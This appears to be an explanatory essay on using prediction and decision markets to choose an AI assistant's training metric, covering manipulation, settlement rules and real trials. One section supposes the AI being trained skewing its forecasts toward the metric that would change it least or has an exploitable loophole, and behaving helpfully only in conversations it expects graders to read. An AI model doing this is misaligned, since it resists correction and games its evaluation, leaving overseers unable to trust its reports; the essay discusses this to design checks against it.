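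Separate markets for every combination of confounders are impractical, but an AI system can estimate the outcome for hundreds of combinations at little cost and without any bets. Alexander says at least one company tries something like this, though no study has measured how well it works. The Forecasting Research Institute is preparing a test with the strategy game *Freeciv*, in which researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and observe its effect.

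Even if an AI can answer the question directly, a market may still be useful because traders may know things the AI doesn't. The company could sensibly use the AI forecast as the starting price and spend the subsidy on that extra information. Suppose the true chance of a favourable verdict is 70 percent and b is $149,000. If the price starts at 50 cents and traders correct it, the company pays them $12,300 on average when the market settles. If an AI forecast starts it at 65 cents, the company pays about $840. The remaining error may come from something only the engineers know, such as the loophole in metric B, and they will need a reward worth their time.

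### Many copies of one opinion

A company could fill its market with a hundred AI traders in an afternoon, but they would have much less than a hundred traders' worth of information if they made the same mistakes. If N forecasts each have an error variance V, and the correlation between any two errors is c, the variance of their average error is

V × (c + (1 − c)/N).

If ten forecasts have independent errors of 5 points each, their average has an error of 1.6 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has an error of 4.5 points, and adding any number of forecasters would reduce it by less than a tenth of a point.

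Forecasts from real AI systems seem to be highly correlated. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) tested five forecasters based on leading language models and one specially trained model on Metaculus questions. The strongest general models made very similar predictions, and the paper concludes that a group becomes more accurate by including models with different errors, not by adding more samples. Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, reached a similar conclusion with 15 models and 254 questions from Manifold. Weighted combinations of all the models did better than any single model. But the models, which could not search the internet, were still much less accurate than the market, even when Douven used the market price from the date each model's training data ended.

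Adding weak forecasters can make an average worse. In its spring tournament, Metaculus found that the best AI system alone scored 4.5 points below the professionals, while teams of two to ten scored about 2 points below. Larger teams did worse. In the summer tournament, a team of all 274 AI systems scored 12 points below the professionals, far behind the team of ten.

Giving one model different roles may not help much either. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tested five ways of organizing the same model into a team on the same 100 Polymarket questions. No two arrangements differed significantly in accuracy after correction for multiple comparisons, although 100 questions are too few to rule out modest differences.

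Human traders may also be less independent than they look. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) points out that many people can privately consult the same AI system. If the twelve engineers all ask one model which metric is best, their bets may agree because they all relied on the same wrong answer.

If every AI trader overrates all three metrics by 5 points, the error is harmless because the ranking stays the same. An error that favours one metric can change the ranking, for example if the models all overrate written rubrics because they resemble the instructions the models were trained to follow. Hanson's rule at least avoids paying for copies of a trader, since the first one moves the price and the others, whose estimates match the new price, earn nothing. The company can get more for its money by using a few models from different developers and giving each different evidence, such as the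 pilot results, customer complaints or the code that calculates the metric.

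## Traders who want a particular metric to win

The traders discussed so far care only about the profit on their bets. But the company's choice of metric also brings gains and losses outside the market. If the company adopts the hired graders' rubric (metric C), the firm that supplies the graders gets a contract that may be worth far more than anything it could win by trading.

Such a firm can move prices to steer the company's choice. It can also change the settlement outcome, for example by getting a friendly expert onto the panel. Anyone with early access to pilot results or panel marks can trade on them, whether or not they care which metric wins. A remedy for one problem can make another worse. Banning employees from trading would stop them from profiting from inside information, but it would also remove the people best able to correct a manipulated price.

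| Who could gain | By moving the price | By changing the settlement outcome | By trading on inside knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A developer that scores well on one metric, when a regulator is choosing | Buys contracts on that metric | Gives the panel its best answers | Knows its own unpublished scores |
| A seller of evaluations | Bets against rival metrics | Supplies or trains the panel's experts | Knows how its graders mark |
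| The company's staff | Back the metric their team built | Alter the sample of conversations | Have seen the pilot results |
| An AI system that the company will train on the chosen metric | Gives a slanted forecast | Writes the answers that the panel marks | May have read the code that calculates the metric |

### Why a manipulator attracts opponents

Hanson argues in a chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's collection *Information Markets* (2006) that manipulators can make prices more accurate. A manipulator who buys a contract for more than it is worth loses money on average to the people who sell to her. To them she is no different from a gambler who bets on a hunch. When traders expect manipulators, they bet more on what they already know and spend more on research, because there is more money to win. If they have enough money, their larger bets cancel the manipulator's effect on the price, and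 their extra research makes it more accurate than it would have been without her.

*A Manipulator Can Aid Prediction Market Accuracy* (Hanson and Oprea, 2009) models a market in which other traders are unsure what price a manipulator wants. The target they expect on average has no effect on prices, because they allow for it. More uncertainty about the target can raise average accuracy, because it makes informed trading more profitable.

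Individual prices can still be wrong. Suppose traders think the grading firm is equally likely to push C up by 10 points or not at all. They will subtract 5 points, so the price will end up 5 points too high if the firm pushes it up and 5 points too low if it doesn't. Hanson's post *Rah Price Manipulators* accepts that a given purchase raises the price if everyone else's actions stay the same. His claim is about the average over all the motives and information that traders might have.

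Suppose, using the company's numbers, that the correct prices are 70 for the seven-day measure (metric B) and 66 for C, and that the liquidity parameter b is $149,000, as in the example of thin trading. The grading firm spends $23,000 betting against B, which lowers B's price to 60. For the argument to hold, there must be a trader who knows that the correct price is 70 and can put up $43,000 to return it there. She expects to earn about $3,200, all from the grading firm.

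But she needs the $43,000. The cheapest way just to put B back in front is to bet about $14,000 against C, and a dozen experts with $1,000 each have only $12,000 between them.

The grading firm can also lose money only if its bets settle, which requires the company to adopt B. If nobody corrects the price, the company adopts C, the market on B is void, and the firm gets its $23,000 back.

Finally, traders have to guess why someone is selling. When B's price falls, the seller may want the grading contract, or she may have found a loophole in B. A reader of Hanson's post asked how an insider with real information could prove that she wasn't a manipulator. If she can't, suspicion reduces the influence of honest experts as well as dishonest ones.

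Hanson also notes that manipulation might reduce the average error and still increase the harm, if the remaining errors come when they do the most damage. His example is a terrorist who misleads a market more often before large attacks than before small ones. This matters for safety metrics because a developer hiding a dangerous loophole has more reason to manipulate the price than one hiding a harmless flaw. As a partial remedy, Hanson suggests contracts that pay according to the amount of harm instead of whether any harm occurs.

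### Experiments with manipulators

Hanson tested his argument in the laboratory with Ryan Oprea and David Porter in 2006. *Affecting Policy by Manipulating Prediction Markets* (Deck, Lin and Porter, 2011) describes the design. People traded an asset that would pay one of three amounts. Half of them knew one of the two amounts it would not pay, and the other half knew the other, so together they could work out what it would pay. In some sessions, certain traders also earned a bonus that rose with the median price. The other traders knew which way these traders wanted to push the price and allowed for it, so the manipulation failed.

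In *Can Manipulators Mislead Prediction Market Observers?* (2008), Oprea, Porter and colleagues added observers who watched the prices and forecast the asset's value. Some traders earned more if the observers forecast a particular value. These traders tried to move prices, but this did not make the observers' forecasts less accurate.

In both experiments the manipulators lost their own money on bad trades. Deck and colleagues removed that penalty. Eight traders each received a clue about whether an asset would pay 100 or nothing, and each clue had a two-thirds chance of being correct. A manipulator joined them in 16 of 20 rounds. The manipulator knew the answer, held a third of the cash, and earned money only when observers backed the wrong outcome. In sessions without manipulators, the correlation between the average price and the best estimate from all the clues was 0.69, or 0.59 when traders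 had more cash. In the session with manipulators it was 0.02.

Deck and colleagues deliberately designed their experiment to favour the manipulator, and they ran only one session of each kind. But a firm with a large contract at stake has incentives similar to the manipulator's, since its trading losses would hardly matter by comparison. It would need only $6,000 to hold a third of the money in a market with twelve other traders who have $1,000 each.

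Each of those rounds lasted three minutes, whereas the company's markets would run for weeks. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tracked prices for longer in 817 markets on Manifold, the site that hosted the test with the two coins. Each market had at least ten traders. For each one, they chose at random whether to buy until the price rose by 5 percentage points, sell until it fell by 5, or do nothing. The price gap between the raised and lowered markets therefore started at about 10 points. It was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60 days.

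Some markets recovered faster than others:

| Feature of the market | Share of the gap gone after a week, with the feature | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus has the same question | 47% | 23% |
| Someone traded in the previous 24 hours | 51% | 19% |
| The number of traders is above the median | 33% | 17% |

The differences for Metaculus and for the number of traders are only weakly significant. Rasooly and Rozzi could not assign these features at random, so something else may explain the differences, but all three fit their model. In the model, traders with little evidence of their own treat the price as evidence, and a shock never fades if they rely on the price completely. An independent estimate makes them rely on it less. Rasooly and Rozzi also suspect that their shocks lasted because 5 points is small enough to look plausible.

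Manifold's users were playing for charity donations and reputation, so Rasooly and Rozzi repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency convertible into dollars. Each shock moved the price by 4 points and cost $16 on average. The price gap seemed to close faster, but on every day they recorded, prices were higher in the markets they had pushed up.

Metric B leads metric C by 4 points. A trader who raised C by 5 points and lowered B by 5 would put C ahead by 6. If these price changes faded as Rasooly and Rozzi's did on Manifold, C would still lead by 1.6 points two months later. The company's markets would also have few traders and no independent estimate, and Rasooly and Rozzi's price changes lasted longest in markets like that.

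The Manifold results show that traders don't automatically correct manipulated prices. They don't refute Hanson, because Manifold's traders had no particular reason to expect a manipulator, so they had no reason to look for one. The company should tell traders who stands to gain from each metric, though even this has a drawback. In laboratory experiments, managers who merely suspect manipulation make worse decisions because they stop trusting accurate prices.

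### When bets settle only after a random choice

Settling bets only on random choices removes selection bias, but it also protects manipulators from their losses. Some critics of futarchy have calculated by how much. Suppose the company is choosing between two metrics. One percent of the time it tosses a coin, and the bets on the metric the coin picks settle. The rest of the time it refunds every bet and adopts the metric with the higher price in 80 percent of cases. A firm wins a prize worth V if the company adopts its metric on the strength of the price, and it stakes L to keep that price on top. Its expected gain is

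0.99 × 0.8 × V − 0.01 × L/2.

The firm breaks even when L is 2(0.99)(0.8)V/0.01, or about 158 times V. For a contract worth $100,000, it could stake $15.8 million and still break even. If bets settled every time the company adopted the metric, the firm would break even at a stake of only $100,000. If the company chose at random 5 percent of the time, the multiple would be about 30.

The calculation assumes that the firm loses its whole stake in half of the random cases, when the coin picks its metric, and nothing in the other half. That overstates the firm's losses if the contracts pay the panel's score, because a contract bought for 71 cents might still pay 66. But the calculation also overstates the gain from manipulation, because it counts the full prize even though the metric might have won anyway, and it ignores interest. If the exchange held $15.8 million for two months, the firm would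 lose about $105,000 in interest at 4 percent a year, which is more than the prize.

Opponents have the more serious problem. Returning B from 60 to 70 was worth $3,200 to an informed trader when bets on the adopted metric always settled, but it is worth only $16 if they settle one time in 200.

Defenders of random settlement reply that the company can restore the incentive with a larger subsidy. If it makes b 200 times larger, the correction is worth $3,200 again. The grading firm would then have to put up $4.6 million to lower B to 60, and its opponent would need $8.6 million to reverse that. Lottery collateral would reduce these amounts to about $23,000 and $43,000. The company could owe traders up to $21 million and would have to insure against that liability.

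With these changes, random settlement has one advantage over the ordinary market. The grading firm expects to lose $3,200 on its push even if the push succeeds, because the coin may still pick B. That alone won't deter a firm with $79,200 to gain on average, since it could repeat the push about 25 times before its losses used up that gain. Opponents can protect the market, since they expect to earn $3,200 each time they trade against the push, but only if enough of them have the money and know what B is worth.

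Monroe and Waggoner (2024), in *Public Projects with Preferences and Predictions*, prove a general version of the reply. Their mechanism combines a forecasting stage with a vote in which every option keeps some chance of winning. As the forecasting stage grows, the penalty for misreporting can grow without limit, so people whose stakes are small compared with the total benefit gain almost nothing by distorting the forecasts. The result gives the least protection against traders with large stakes, such as a firm whose survival depends on a single contract.

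### Changing the result or learning it early

Hanson calls the second kind of foul play sabotage. In 2006 he knew of no one who had used financial markets to profit from it. The closest case he found was Roger Duronio, an employee of the brokerage PaineWebber, who set off a destructive program in 1,000 company computers in 2002 after betting $20,000 that the share price would fall. The program did $3 million in damage, but the price did not fall, and investigators soon caught him.

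A panel's score is much easier for one person to move than a company's share price. Raising ten of the 500 marks by 50 points each would raise the average by one point. On a panel of three, replacing the strictest of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists with the most lenient would move the average by almost 5 points, which is more than B's lead over C.

Expecting such tampering can affect the choice of metric before any tampering happens. If traders expect the grading firm to control the panel, they will correctly forecast a high score for C, and the company will adopt C. The price would then predict the score accurately but be useless as a guide to helpfulness.

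Exchanges have begun to protect the data that settle their bets. Carter (2026), in *Polymarket ajuste la résolution des marchés de crypto-monnaies pour contrer la manipulation*, reports that Polymarket now settles markets on seven cryptocurrencies by an average price over time, so a brief trade in the currency itself has little effect on the result. Gil (2026), in *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co*, reports that Kalshi has arranged to verify some weather bets with data from The Weather Company. A company could similarly pay an outside organisation to appoint the panel of experts and sample the conversations, but this would offer less protection because experts' opinions are easier to influence than the weather.

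Trading on inside knowledge has produced more cases, though the ones described here are charges and inquiries, not convictions. A soldier faces charges of turning $33,000 into more than $400,000 with bets on the capture of Nicolás Maduro, Venezuela's leader (Tupikova, *Polymarket Referred Dozens of Its Own Traders to the Justice Department*, 2026). A KPMG employee reportedly faces charges over bets on the firm's audit clients (Tupikova, *KPMG Employee Reportedly Faces Charges Over Polymarket Bets on Audit Clients*, 2026). In October 2026, Kalshi was examining a handful of small bets that had correctly named the next White House press secretary (ABC 10 News, *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump's next press secretary*, 2026).

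*'Survival is at stake'* (ABC News, 2026) describes insider trading as betting on an event by people connected to it. By that definition, nearly everyone the company wants in its market is an insider. The engineer who knows of a loophole in metric B has the information the company most needs, and she may prevent a bad choice if she trades before the decision.

Once the company has chosen a metric, early knowledge of the panel's marks is worth much less to it. A panelist who trades on marks she has just given takes money from other traders without improving any decision. The closest parallel is an auditor, who also learns about a client before the public does. The company can prevent most such trading by closing the market when it adopts a metric, and it can bar panelists from trading at any time. But closing early prevents traders from selling their contracts while they wait for the panel,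 which makes the bets less attractive. Federal derivatives law would also apply on an American exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (Levin, Deegan and colleagues, 2026, *Prediction Markets and Market Misconduct*).

### An AI system's stake in its own metric

AI forecasts could make thin markets much cheaper to run, but the forecasting model may be the one the company is about to train. Its forecasts could be biased even if it isn't trying to influence the result. For example, a model that earlier training rewarded for pleasing users might overestimate how well user ratings work as a metric, making the price as wrong as manipulation would. A model that reasons about its own training could also skew its forecasts towards the metric that would change it least, or towards one with a loophole it can already exploit. There seems to be no documented case of this in a market.

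Hanson's argument mostly doesn't apply here. Traders can guess what a grading firm wants, but they may not know which way a model's forecast leans. A model that is wrong also loses the company's money rather than its own.

The company could check for a slant by giving the model the same evidence twice, described once as being about its own training and once as being about another developer's assistant. If it forecast a score of 72 for metric C in the first case and 66 in the second, the company should distrust the difference. A capable model might recognise the test, so forecasting models from developers with no stake in the result would be safer. However, those models may lack information that the assistant's own model has about loopholes in the metric. The company could still ask the assistant's own model for evidence that people can check, such as an answer that scores well on C without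 helping anyone.

The assistant also writes the answers that settle the bets. If it could tell which conversations the panel will read, it could be helpful only in those. Drawing 500 conversations at random after they have ended makes this difficult, because the assistant would have to treat every customer as a possible test.

### What the safeguards cost

A position limit caps how much one person can bet. In Hanson's example, an employee would gain $200 in professional reputation if her project finished on time, and the company considers $100 enough to keep her from sabotaging it. The company can let her pay $50 for a contract that pays $100 if the project is late, because she would still be $100 better off if it finished on time than if it was late. But with b at $149,000, a $50 bet moves a price of 50 cents by less than a fiftieth of a point. The limit applies to bets on failure, which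 an engineer would use to warn about a loophole. People can also get around it by betting through a second account or a friend.

Disclosure preserves more information than a ban. Hanson concluded in his 2002 slides that making a group's net trades visible is better than banning the group from trading. If everyone could see that the grading firm's staff had bought $20,000 of contracts on C, other traders could discount those purchases. The staff could still bet against C, which would be much more convincing. But an engineer may not want her manager to see her betting against the manager's favourite metric. Publishing only group totals would help, unless the group has just two or three members. Other traders may also copy a known expert before she has finished buying, which reduces her reward for research.

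The company can also base its decision on average prices over a week, so that a 10-point push lasting an hour moves the result by only 0.06 points. This works against last-minute attacks but not against distortions that fade slowly, as on Manifold, where three quarters of the shock remained after a week. Averaging also gives little weight to honest late news. If an engineer finds a loophole on the last day and lowers a price by 14 points, the average falls by only 2. Deck and colleagues found that outstanding offers to buy and sell remained informative when manipulators had ruined the prices of completed trades, so the company could look at offers as well. If it announced a rule based on them, though, manipulators would post misleading offers.

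Blinded settlement protects the panel. The experts already don't know which metric the company used, and they shouldn't know the prices or who has bet. Hiding the experts' names from traders makes the experts harder to bribe, but it also hides their standards. Traders who couldn't tell whether the company had appointed the lenient or the strict panel from the earlier example would price user ratings at 59.5 and the rubric at 69. The company would then adopt the rubric even if it had appointed the lenient panel, which would have preferred user ratings. The company can avoid this mistake by publishing the panel's written standard and a few dozen marked examples without naming the experts, as long as it keeps those examples out of the assistant's training data.

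## What trials of decision markets have shown

Few organisations have made a real choice by following the prices in a decision market. Nobody seems to have used them to pick a training metric for an AI system, and the closest case is a choice among AI safety projects. In autumn 2025 Geodesic, a new AI safety company, had nine project ideas for a student research programme in Cambridge, England, and room for three. It sorted the ideas into three groups by mentor and invited anyone to bet on them with play money on Manifold. After about two weeks it would run the project with the best forecast in each group.

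A research project has no share price, so Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* (2025) lists five yes-or-no measures of success and ranks the projects by the average of their five prices. The students started on 1 December 2025, which gives these deadlines:

| Measure | Last possible date |
|---|---|
| A post on the forum LessWrong within six months, with 50 upvotes within a month of posting | 1 July 2026 |
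| 150 upvotes for that post within the same month | 1 July 2026 |
| A paper on a public preprint server within nine months | 1 September 2026 |
| Acceptance at one of three leading machine-learning conferences within six months of upload | 1 March 2027 |
| Ten citations within a year of upload | 1 September 2027 |

One winning project examines whether a model that fakes good behaviour during training keeps its original goals. The second examines whether language models can monitor their own predictions. The third examines whether models learn which tasks humans can oversee well, and resist applying their training to other tasks. The first three measures had come due by December 2026, but the last two can stay open well into 2027, so the forecasts cannot yet be fully scored.

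### An average that favours long shots

Three of the five measures are conditional on another measure. If a project produces no paper, the markets on acceptance and citations are void. The market on 150 upvotes is void unless the post first reaches 50. Bolton Bailey, who ran the test with the two coins, asked how these conditions affect the average, using an example with two projects and the three measures about papers.

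| | Paper | Accepted | Ten citations | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A, market prices | 80% | 50% | 50% | 60% |
| Project B, market prices | 20% | 100% | 100% | 73% |
| Project A, chance of reaching each result | 80% | 40% | 40% | 53% |
| Project B, chance of reaching each result | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Project B has the higher average price, although project A is at least twice as likely to reach each of the three results. The prices for acceptance and citations are conditional on a paper existing, so the organiser has to multiply them by the chance that one exists before averaging.

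Geodesic confirmed that B would win and agreed that the multiplied figures probably made more sense. It kept the simple average so that people could easily see which project was ahead. It also thought such cases were unlikely, because a small team can fairly easily write some paper in nine months. That defence works if all the projects are about equally likely to produce a paper, but the ranking can also be wrong with less extreme numbers. Under the simple average, a project with prices of 95, 30 and 30 percent loses to one with 75, 42 and 42, but it wins by 51 percent to 46 when the conditional prices are multiplied out.

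The company with the support assistant could easily make the same mistake. Suppose it averages the percentage of problems that stay solved with the percentage of customers with solved problems who are satisfied. An assistant that solves 20 percent of problems and satisfies all of those customers scores 60. One that solves 70 percent and satisfies 45 percent of those customers scores 57.5, even though it gives more customers a solution they like (31.5 percent against 20).

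A reader on LessWrong raised a different worry, that rewarding upvotes would encourage people to game the forum. Geodesic answered that it used upvotes as a measure and not as a target, since mentors and students gained nothing extra from them. It acknowledged that selecting projects by predicted upvotes is still a form of optimisation. But picking the best of two, three or four ideas is a very weak form. Training an assistant on a metric is much stronger, so the trial can't show whether a metric would remain a good proxy under that training.

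Another reader asked whether Geodesic would make some of its choices at random. Geodesic declined, saying that the market itself made the decision and the mentors were trading in it, as Hanson recommends. This arrangement should keep selection bias small. But without random choices, no result will ever settle the 30 bets on the six rejected projects.

### Weak options at Ford

Ford's markets on car features include results for options that looked weak. In 2010 (the LessWrong post about the bronze bull gives a date a few years earlier), Ford let employees in marketing, engineering and vehicle design bet on 48 possible features, such as a built-in vacuum cleaner. A contract paid out if interest in a focus group reached a set level at a stated price. Ford wanted to know how well each feature would eventually sell, and it used focus groups as a quicker substitute, much as the company uses its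 panel. The traders competed for a few $100 gift certificates.

In *Corporate Prediction Markets*, Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013) found that contracts on features were badly overpriced when they traded below about 70 cents. Their regression implies that a contract priced at 50 cents paid out only about 26 percent of the time, while one priced at 80 cents paid out about 77 percent. Features with mixed support among employees seem never to have reached the required level.

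The prices were much more accurate as a ranking than as estimates, because features with higher prices did perform better. A company that only wants to choose the best of three metrics could tolerate inflated prices. They would mislead it if it adopted any new metric whose price exceeded a fixed threshold, or if it compared the inflated prices of three mediocre candidates with the known score of its current metric.

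Several explanations are possible:

- **The starting price.** An automated trader opened every market at 50 cents, and thin trading might have left weak features near that price. But the pattern was the same when Cowgill and Zitzewitz looked only at trades after the hundredth in each market.
- **Optimism.** Employees may like their own company's ideas. At Ford, being optimistic always meant buying, so the data cannot separate optimism from a simple preference for buying over selling.
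- **Inexperience.** The data cover only 15 days. Pricing errors in Ford's sales markets and in Google's internal markets faded over time, as poor traders left and the others learned.
- **Selection or bad records.** Traders may have read too much into Ford's decision to test a feature, or some cancelled bets may look like failures, although the 2013 draft says that focus groups eventually saw every feature.

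Inexperience among traders seems the problem most likely to recur when a company chooses a metric only once, because they would have no earlier rounds to learn from.

After two weeks, Ford began settling the bets on the final market price instead of focus-group results. Cowgill and Zitzewitz give no reason for the change, though it would have saved the expense of focus groups. They call the new markets beauty contests, in which any price can hold if all the traders expect it. Ford's markets apparently lacked the protections of Srinivasan and colleagues' self-resolving markets, such as ending at a random time and paying the last traders a flat fee. Cowgill and Zitzewitz could not get the matching focus-group results, so they had no way to tell whether the prices became less accurate.

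Ford said in 2011 that the trading had led it to decide against the vacuum cleaner and a Ford-branded bicycle carrier. These were not strictly decision markets, because Ford did not use prices to decide which features to test. It combined the market's forecast with the focus group's answer to get a less noisy estimate, since focus groups are small. An AI company could do the same with a panel that marks only a few conversations.

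The same paper reports that at Google, members of a project's team and their friends made 10 percent of the trades in the markets about it, and they leaned towards optimism. Longer-serving engineers at headquarters traded the other way and made money. This is encouraging for a market where staff can bet on a metric they built, provided that enough well-informed colleagues have no stake in it. Managers may be a bigger obstacle. Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four companies where senior managers asked for markets to be closed or scaled back after prices had forecast trouble for a project.

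### Experiments that scientists repeated

In the best-designed of these trials, Holzmeister and colleagues used a decision market to choose 26 published experiments to repeat: 12 with high prices, 12 with low prices and two picked at random. A bet paid out if the new experiment found a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Ten of the 12 high-priced experiments met this standard (83 percent), compared with four of the 12 low-priced ones (33 percent) and neither of the two picked at random.

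A difference this large would arise by chance about 4 percent of the time if prices were unrelated to the results, which Holzmeister and colleagues call suggestive evidence. They also asked the same 162 social scientists for their own estimates before trading began. The average estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the final prices and a Brier score of 0.202, against 0.188 for the market (lower is better). The market was clearly more accurate on only one of the two measures of error. A survey would have been cheaper and nearly as accurate, as with the chemists who bet on research grades.

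The trial also shows how much depends on the outcome used to settle the market. Holzmeister and colleagues checked the 26 experiments against other definitions of success, and most gave similar answers. Under one definition, however, a replication succeeds if its effect doesn't differ significantly from the original. By that standard, six of the 12 high-priced experiments failed but only three of the 12 low-priced ones did, so the prices would have misled anyone who understood "replicates" in this sense. The traders, though, were betting on the definition used to settle the market. The alternative is also easier for small original studies to pass, because their estimates were so imprecise that almost any new result is compatible with them.

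The researchers repeated the experiments that traders had priced low, so they could check forecasts that an ordinary decision market would have voided. A developer is unlikely to adopt the metric with the worst forecast just to learn from it. The traders also had an easier question, because whether an experiment replicates does not depend on its market price or on why someone chose to repeat it, whereas adopting a metric changes the assistant that the panel will judge.

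### A market and a committee choose from the same list

Optimism, an organisation behind a group of linked blockchains called the Superchain, compared a market with a committee in spring 2025. Traders and Optimism's Grants Council each picked five projects from the same list of 22, and every project picked was to get one grant of 100,000 OP, Optimism's currency. Traders used play tokens to bet on the increase over 84 days in each project's total value locked, which is the dollar value of the assets that users have deposited with it. According to Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings*, 430 people took part, not counting 4,122 suspected bots that the organisers removed.

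The traders and the Council each picked five projects, and two were on both lists. The traders' five grew by about $32.5 million more than the Council's, mainly because of Balancer & Beets, which the Council had ranked sixth, one point short of a grant. The traders picked the two projects that grew most, but also the one that did worst. The result is only weak evidence for the market, because the lists differed by just three projects each and one more point from the Council for Balancer & Beets would have removed most of the gap.

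The forecasts were far too high. Traders expected their five projects to grow by a total of $239 million, but the actual growth was about $31 million. Optimism suggests this happened because traders had no real money to lose, every forecast started at $50 million, and traders could raise a forecast to win a grant for a project they liked. The prizes for traders were also small compared with the grants. Optimism's *Announcing Forecaster Rewards* (2025) lists prizes for 30 traders totaling 10,000 OP, a tenth of a single grant. On Optimism's forum, one group of participants complained that teams could easily coordinate bets on their own projects. Another participant, who had started with only 100 play tokens, noticed that selling in one market would have changed the top five.

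People also disagreed about what the measure meant. Traders ranked Rocket Pool first and the Council ranked it second, but its official growth was zero. Some participants apparently expected the measure to include deposits of Rocket Pool's token with other projects, but the definition on the trading page covered only deposits with Rocket Pool itself. Others pointed out that a measure in dollars rises and falls with currency prices, whatever the project does. The price of OP fell during the trial, so the grants were worth less than traders had assumed.

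A member of the Council also objected to the comparison. The Council normally studies detailed applications, but the member wrote that this time it had little more than names on a spreadsheet, and that some voters left places blank. The member said a random selection would have made a better comparison. Optimism replied that the Council had been free to run its usual process and that the organisers had advised it to.

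Even with accurate forecasts, the grants might have gone to the wrong projects. Traders forecast how much each project would grow if it received a grant, so a project that was already growing fast would score well even if the grant added nothing. Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* tested whether the traders' grants had an effect by comparing projects just above and just below the cut-off, where the fifth and sixth forecasts differed by less than 0.1 percent. Funded projects seemed to grow more, but the effect was no longer statistically significant after the analysis adjusted for their earlier growth. With five funded projects and 17 others, the analysis could have missed a real effect.

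This last problem is less serious when the company chooses a metric. Each grant went to a different project with its own history, while the company would train the same assistant on A, B or C. The assistant's starting quality is the same in all three markets, so the metric with the highest expected score also has the largest expected improvement.

### Organisations that follow prices all the time

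MetaDAO, which launched on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, uses a decision market to run its ordinary business. For each proposal, people trade MetaDAO's token in two markets, one conditional on the proposal passing and the other on it failing. The proposal passes if the token's price is sufficiently higher in the first market. Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* reports that at least a dozen other teams have used MetaDAO's system, including Drift, Sanctum and Marinade.

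According to its own disclosure, which Blockworks publishes, MetaDAO makes all its decisions through this mechanism. They include the contract with its development company, worth up to $240,000 a month, and the destruction of 970,000 of its original million tokens. Hanson is a paid adviser, with 0.1 percent of the tokens. But the disclosure also says that a small group of keyholders, directed by the development company, can upgrade the software and in some circumstances can cancel or remove proposals. MetaDAO plans to give up these powers eventually.

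Decision markets may need a group of people to screen proposals. The essay *Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes how a proposer can push the "pass" price above the "fail" price without creating matching value for token holders. The remedies it proposes require human reviewers, who could approve their own harmful proposals and block proposals from others. A company that let anyone nominate a metric would also need someone to screen the nominations, and would have to monitor that person.

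The 2026 financial figures do not measure how good the decisions were. Blockworks Research's *Futarchy everywhere*, citing MetaDAO's report to its token holders, reports revenue of $556,000 for the first quarter, down from $2.52 million the previous quarter. In July the treasury held about $1.25 million, the token's market value was $108 million, and its price was about 56 percent below the previous October's high. The revenue comes from trading fees, so it mostly reflects trading volume. The token's price moves with the whole cryptocurrency market and with events such as new exchange listings, and no one can observe what it would have been if the rejected proposals had passed.

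MetaDAO also avoids the hardest part of the company's problem, because its goal is a valuable token and the token always has a market price. Traders who back the right version own something they can sell at once. Helpfulness has no such price, so the company must define an outcome that will settle the market and wait for it.

### Why so few comparisons exist

An organisation can tell whether a market chooses better than another method only if it knows what the other method would have chosen and how that choice would have turned out. Most trials lack at least one of these facts.

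| Trial | Another method's choice on record? | Results for options the market ranked low? |
|---|---|---|
| Geodesic's projects | None announced | No |
| Ford's features | No | Yes, for features that focus groups saw |
| Repeated experiments | Yes, a survey of the same people | Yes, for the 12 lowest |
| Optimism's grants | Yes, the Grants Council | Yes, though most had no grant |
| MetaDAO's proposals | No | No |

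Optimism could compare the two methods because it had enough grants for both. A company that adopts only one metric can't make that comparison. Suppose the market predicts that a panel will give metric B a score of 70 and metric C a score of 66, while a committee prefers C. The company adopts B, and the panel gives it 68. The market's prediction looks accurate, but C might have scored 75. Because C was not adopted, the bets on it are void and the committee can't find out whether it was right.

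The company could record both choices every time and toss a coin to decide which to follow when they differ. Suppose they differ 40 percent of the time, the market's choice then scores 2 points higher on average, and panel scores vary between decisions with a standard deviation of 10 points. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference, the company would need 784 disagreements, or about 1,960 decisions, which would take 39 years at 50 decisions a year. If it instead measured improvement over the previous assistant, and this reduced the standard deviation to 4 points, it would still need about six years.

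The company could learn faster by training two copies of the assistant whenever the methods disagreed, one on each method's choice, and having the panel score both. If the gap between the two copies' scores had a standard deviation of 5 points, about 50 disagreements would be enough, which would take two and a half years. But the company would have to pay for a second training run in 40 percent of cases.

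## Choosing metrics for AI training and for AI rules

No AI developer seems to have used a conditional market to choose a reward signal or benchmark, and no regulator seems to have used one to choose a measure for its rules. Nobody seems to have published a plan to do either. Researchers have combined markets with AI training in other ways.

Some papers use market prices, trading results or actual outcomes to train or rank forecasting models. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) proposes rewarding a model partly for agreeing with market prices and partly for predicting actual outcomes, because a model trained only on prices could hardly learn to beat them. *Future-as-Label* (2026) leaves prices out and scores the model's forecast once the outcome is known. *Prediction Arena* (2026) gives AI models real money to trade on Kalshi and Polymarket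 and measures them by the value of their accounts. In all three cases, the developer already knows that it wants to reward accurate forecasting.

*Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2022) describes a simulation whose mechanism is the closest to the one considered here. A decision maker has to pick one of two urns and wants the type in which two thirds of the balls are red. Several learning programs each get private evidence about the urns and take turns revising a shared forecast. When the decision maker chose partly at random and weighted the payments accordingly, the programs quickly learned to report accurately, as efficiently as a single program with all the evidence. When the decision maker always took the urn with the best forecast, the programs learned to manipulate each other, although the decisions were often surprisingly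 good. The company faces the same problem with metrics in place of urns, except that the programs could practise on one pair of urns after another.

*The Market Is the Reward* (2026) asks researchers to experiment with the rules of markets as well as with the traders. It recommends starting in simulation, stating in advance what the market is supposed to add, and publishing cases where other methods do better. For the support assistant, the main alternative to a market is a set of small trial runs.

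### A procedure for the support assistant

The company could combine trial runs with a market as follows.

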